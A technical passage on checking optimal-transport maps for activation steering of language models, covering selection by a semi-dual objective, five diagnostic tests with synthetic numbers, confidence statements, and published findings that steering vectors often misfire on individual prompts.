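The last two columns agree exactly because neither of the imperfect maps stretches distances. Vacher and Vialard (2021) cover the general case in *Parameter tuning and model selection in Optimal Transport with semi-dual Brenier formulation*. If every candidate stretches distances by factors between a and b, the excess is between the map error divided by 2b and the map error divided by 2a. The candidate with the lowest J then has an error of at most b/a times the smallest error of any candidate, plus sampling error. They prove that the factor b/a can't be improved.

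The ranking can therefore be wrong when candidate maps stretch distances by different amounts. A map that stretches distances by a factor of 4 and has an error of 3 has an excess of 3/8, so it ranks above a map that doesn't stretch distances and has an error of 1, which has an excess of 1/2.

With M candidates, the sampling error in Balakrishnan and colleagues' bound grows only as the square root of log M, but it also grows with the range of φ and φ*, which is very large in 4,096 dimensions. A more practical approach is to score two candidates on the same test activations and estimate the standard error of the difference. In the example above, with 1,000 test activations per side, the scores of the mean shift and the Monge map differ by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05.

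The bound on the selected map's error assumes that the map is smooth. Vacher and Vialard give a one-dimensional example in which the true map has a jump of size 2. Shifting the map sideways by 0.01 produces a map error of about 0.04 but raises the objective J by only 0.0002, so J barely changes when the jump is slightly misplaced.

For an entropic map fitted on samples, by contrast, φ*(y) and therefore J are infinite whenever a new target activation y is not a weighted average of the recorded ones. Vacher and Vialard add a small multiple of ½‖x‖² to φ, and in their synthetic experiments J then nearly always picked the best candidate or one close to it. In the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian example, though, the squared distance from a typical new target activation to the nearest weighted average of recorded ones is about 3,860. With a multiple of 0.01, this adds roughly 193,000 to J, so the score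 depends mainly on the chosen multiple. J does not apply to clustered maps and flows, because they are generally not the gradient of any function.

### Test 1: fit a map where nothing should move

We can set aside some source texts for testing, split the rest at random into two halves, and fit a map from one half to the other with exactly the same method as for the real problem. Both halves come from the same distribution, P, so the correct map moves nothing. The average squared distance that the fitted map moves the test activations is therefore the method's noise level, plus any bias that appears even when the two distributions are equal.

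With 1,000 texts per half, the expected movements in the synthetic case are:

| Map | Average squared movement |
|---|---|
| Mean shift | 0.018 |
| Coordinate-wise affine map | 0.027 |
| Mean shift and a matrix on 50 components | 0.085 |
| Entropic map, ε = 18.8 | about 8.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour map | more than 12 |

The real shift has a squared length of 1, so the noise in the first three maps is well below the signal. That noise would halve with 2,000 examples per side. The entropic map's movement is nearly all shrinkage, which more data would not reduce.

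It is best to average the result over about 20 random splits, then repeat the test on the target texts, which may be more variable. A low result is necessary but not sufficient, because a method that never moves anything would score perfectly. The mean shift also does well on this test even if the real target has a different spread.

### Test 2: refit and compare at new points

To estimate a map's error, one can split the source and target texts into halves, fit one map on the first halves and another on the second, and measure the average squared distance between their outputs on held-out source activations. With 2,000 examples per side, each map is fitted on 1,000, and half of this average is the estimation error at that size. If the error falls like 1/n, a quarter of the average is the error of a map fitted on all 2,000. In the synthetic case, the average is 0.036 for two mean shifts,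 and a quarter of that is 0.009, which matches the earlier calculation.

The two halves of the data must not overlap, or the maps fitted on them will look more alike than they should. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) fitted mean shifts for 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat on subsets drawn from 500 paired examples and compared each with the shift from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and he concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector. But each subset is part of the 500, and the full set has its own sampling error. After correcting for both, a cosine of 0.95 means that a shift from 150 pairs is off by about 40% of the true shift's length, and a shift from all 500 by about 22%.

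Refitting also can't reveal an error that every fit shares. In the synthetic case, two entropic maps with ε = 18.8 would be almost identical, although both have an error of 8.6. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that the bias of the matching between two samples is typically larger than its variance. In the standard Gaussian example, half the disagreement between two nearest-neighbour maps is about 4,100, which is only half of their true error.

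### Test 3: plot the held-out error against the number of examples

To compare sample sizes, one can fit the map on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples per side and compute 2J on the same held-out texts each time. For a mean shift, 2J equals the map error plus an unknown constant, so differences in 2J between sample sizes show how the map error changes, but a single 2J value doesn't show how large the error is.

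In the synthetic case where the target is 30% more spread out in 50 components, doubling the sample from 250 to 500, 1,000 and then 2,000 gives expected drops in 2J of 0.042, 0.021 and 0.010. Each drop is about half the one before, as it should be when the error falls like 1/n. If that pattern continues, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only another 0.010. The user can see the approximation error of 0.40 by scoring a map that also rescales the components, because its 2J is about 0.40 lower.

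For an unrestricted map on data with intrinsic dimension 20, the guaranteed error falls by about 7% each time the number of examples doubles, so the curve shows no sign of levelling off. For maps without a φ, the user can instead plot the disagreement from test 2, which shows the estimation error but not the approximation error.

### Test 4: compare with the mean shift

Comparisons between the fitted map and the mean shift should use the same prompts, layers and token positions for both. The first comparison scales the two edits so that they move held-out source activations equally far on average. The second adjusts the strength of the mean shift until it reduces toxicity as much as the fitted map does, then compares fluency and general knowledge. Makarov made both comparisons for clustered maps, using equal strength settings in the first. A useful third control replaces the map with a constant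 push equal to the map's average push. If the constant push works as well, treating activations differently adds no benefit.

These comparisons need many prompts because toxic continuations are rare after steering. If five of 1,000 continuations are toxic, the measured rate is 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. On Gemma, Rodríguez and colleagues measured 0.54% for the mean shift and 0.56% for the affine map, which are therefore indistinguishable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.5% to 0.25%, a user would need about 9,400 prompts per method.

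The prompts used to choose the strength should be separate from those used for the final comparison. Li and colleagues set aside a quarter of each benchmark for choosing the strength, which is seven or eight of the 30 problems in AIME24.

### Test 5: flag activations far from the fitting sample

We can measure the distance from each recorded source activation to the nearest one from a different text, and use the 99th percentile of these distances as a threshold. About 1% of new activations from P should be farther than this from their nearest recorded source activation. If 20% of the activations during generation are, the results of the other tests don't apply to those activations.

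In the standard Gaussian example, the squared distance from a new activation to the nearest recorded one is typically 7,700, and the test flags anything above about 7,900. It would flag an activation from a distribution with a 10% larger standard deviation in every coordinate, which would be at about 8,500. But moving an activation 10 standard deviations out along a single direction adds only about 100 to the squared distance, which is within the normal variation. The user should therefore also check the range along important directions, including the direction of the mean shift.

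Activation Transport checks whether each coordinate falls within its recorded range. This check is less useful for flagging whole activations, because a single out-of-range value means little. With 2,000 recorded activations, a new one from the same distribution falls outside the recorded range in about 4 of its 4,096 coordinates on average. If the coordinates were independent, more than 10 would be out of range only about 0.3% of the time. The user can weaken the edit for a flagged activation, as the support gate of the Schrödinger bridge method does for whole prompts.

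### Where confidence statements exist

Once the map is fixed, ordinary confidence intervals apply to any average over independent new texts. They can be used for a classifier's accuracy, a difference in J, and the gap between edited and target means along a direction chosen in advance. If the variance along that direction is 1 and each side has 1,000 test texts, the gap has a standard error of 0.045.

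Confidence statements about the Monge map itself are much harder to get. They exist for the mean shift when it is the Monge map, for single coordinates through the confidence bands described earlier, and for the Gaussian map when n is much larger than d. For entropic plans with a fixed ε, Balakrishnan and colleagues describe limit laws that give, for example, a confidence interval for the share of political comments that the plan sends to non-political ones. This interval is for the share under the blurred plan that unlimited data would give, not under the optimal coupling.

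For smooth maps, Balakrishnan and colleagues report a central limit theorem for the fitted map at a single point. It assumes that the user knows P, that both densities have more than two derivatives, and that the data live on a torus (a cube whose opposite faces join up). The user first smooths the target sample over a distance h, which has to shrink more slowly than n^(−1/(d+4)) and faster than n^(−1/(2s+d)), where s is the number of derivatives. At d = 4,096, n = 2,000 and s = 3, both expressions are 0.998. The smoothing would have to cover roughly the whole width of the torus, so the theorem doesn't help here. For maps with jumps, confidence statements exist only in special cases.

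### When map error and behaviour disagree

A map can steer badly even if it passes all the tests on activations, and a poor estimate of the Monge map can still steer well. Vacher and Vialard similarly found that the map with the lowest J was often far from the best at transferring labels in domain adaptation, where a transport map moves labelled examples towards unlabelled ones so that the labels can be reused.

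The map error weights every direction equally, but a language model's output is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured this sensitivity for small changes to a steering vector. It used the curvature, or second derivative, of a loss based on the probability of a chosen first word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Across three models, four tasks and three layers per model, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature ranged from 50 to 3,727. At a ratio of 1,000, an error along the sharpest direction has the same second-order effect on the loss as an error about 32 times as long along the flattest.

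They then split each mean shift into a part along the 15 sharpest directions and the rest. The sharp part held only 1% to 5% of the squared length. Used alone, it pushed the model towards the unwanted word on 53% to 100% of inputs. Removing it from the shift improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions. But each shift came from only 20 pairs of examples, so the benefit may be smaller for shifts fitted on thousands.

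This suggests repeating test 2 on the model's output by steering the same held-out prompts with the maps from the two halves and comparing the next-token probabilities. If the probabilities are nearly the same, the activations differ mostly in directions that don't matter for those prompts.

A well-estimated map can still steer badly. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested mean shifts on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most datasets had 1,000 questions, with 40% used for fitting and 50% for testing. For each question, they measured how much the model's preference for the wanted answer changed as the shift's strength went from −1.5 to 1.5. On several datasets, the shift had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions.

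Part of this variation was unrelated to the behaviour. Although the fitting data were balanced, some shifts worked better when the wanted answer was "A" or "Yes" than when it was "B" or "No". The shifts also tended to work less well when the system prompt or the user's instructions changed, particularly on Qwen.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested shifts in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets, using 250 examples for fitting and 500 for testing. About a third of the test questions moved in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. More fitting data would probably not have solved this problem, since shifts refitted on 200 to 500 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The refits may have shared examples, which would inflate this figure, but sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain so many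 failures.

Braun and colleagues also fitted shifts using seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between these shifts ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but they steered about equally well on average. If two shifts have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.07, the squared distance between them is 1.86 times the squared length of either one, so each has a larger map error as an estimate of the other than making no edit would.

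Behaviours tended to be easier to steer when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two sets were well separated along the mean shift. A user can check the separation before steering, preferably on held-out texts because of the noise described above. A threshold halfway between the two means misclassifies 31% of Gaussian activations if the means are one standard deviation apart, and 2% if they are four standard deviations apart.

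*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classifies steering failures on individual prompts. In 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the model family, the activation pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper interprets as the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. In another 10% to 27%, the model was so sensitive to small perturbations that steering had almost no consistent effect. An average over prompts hides both types of failure, so a user should also report the share of prompts that steering moved the wrong way. If that share is one third of 500 test prompts, its standard error is about 2 percentage points.
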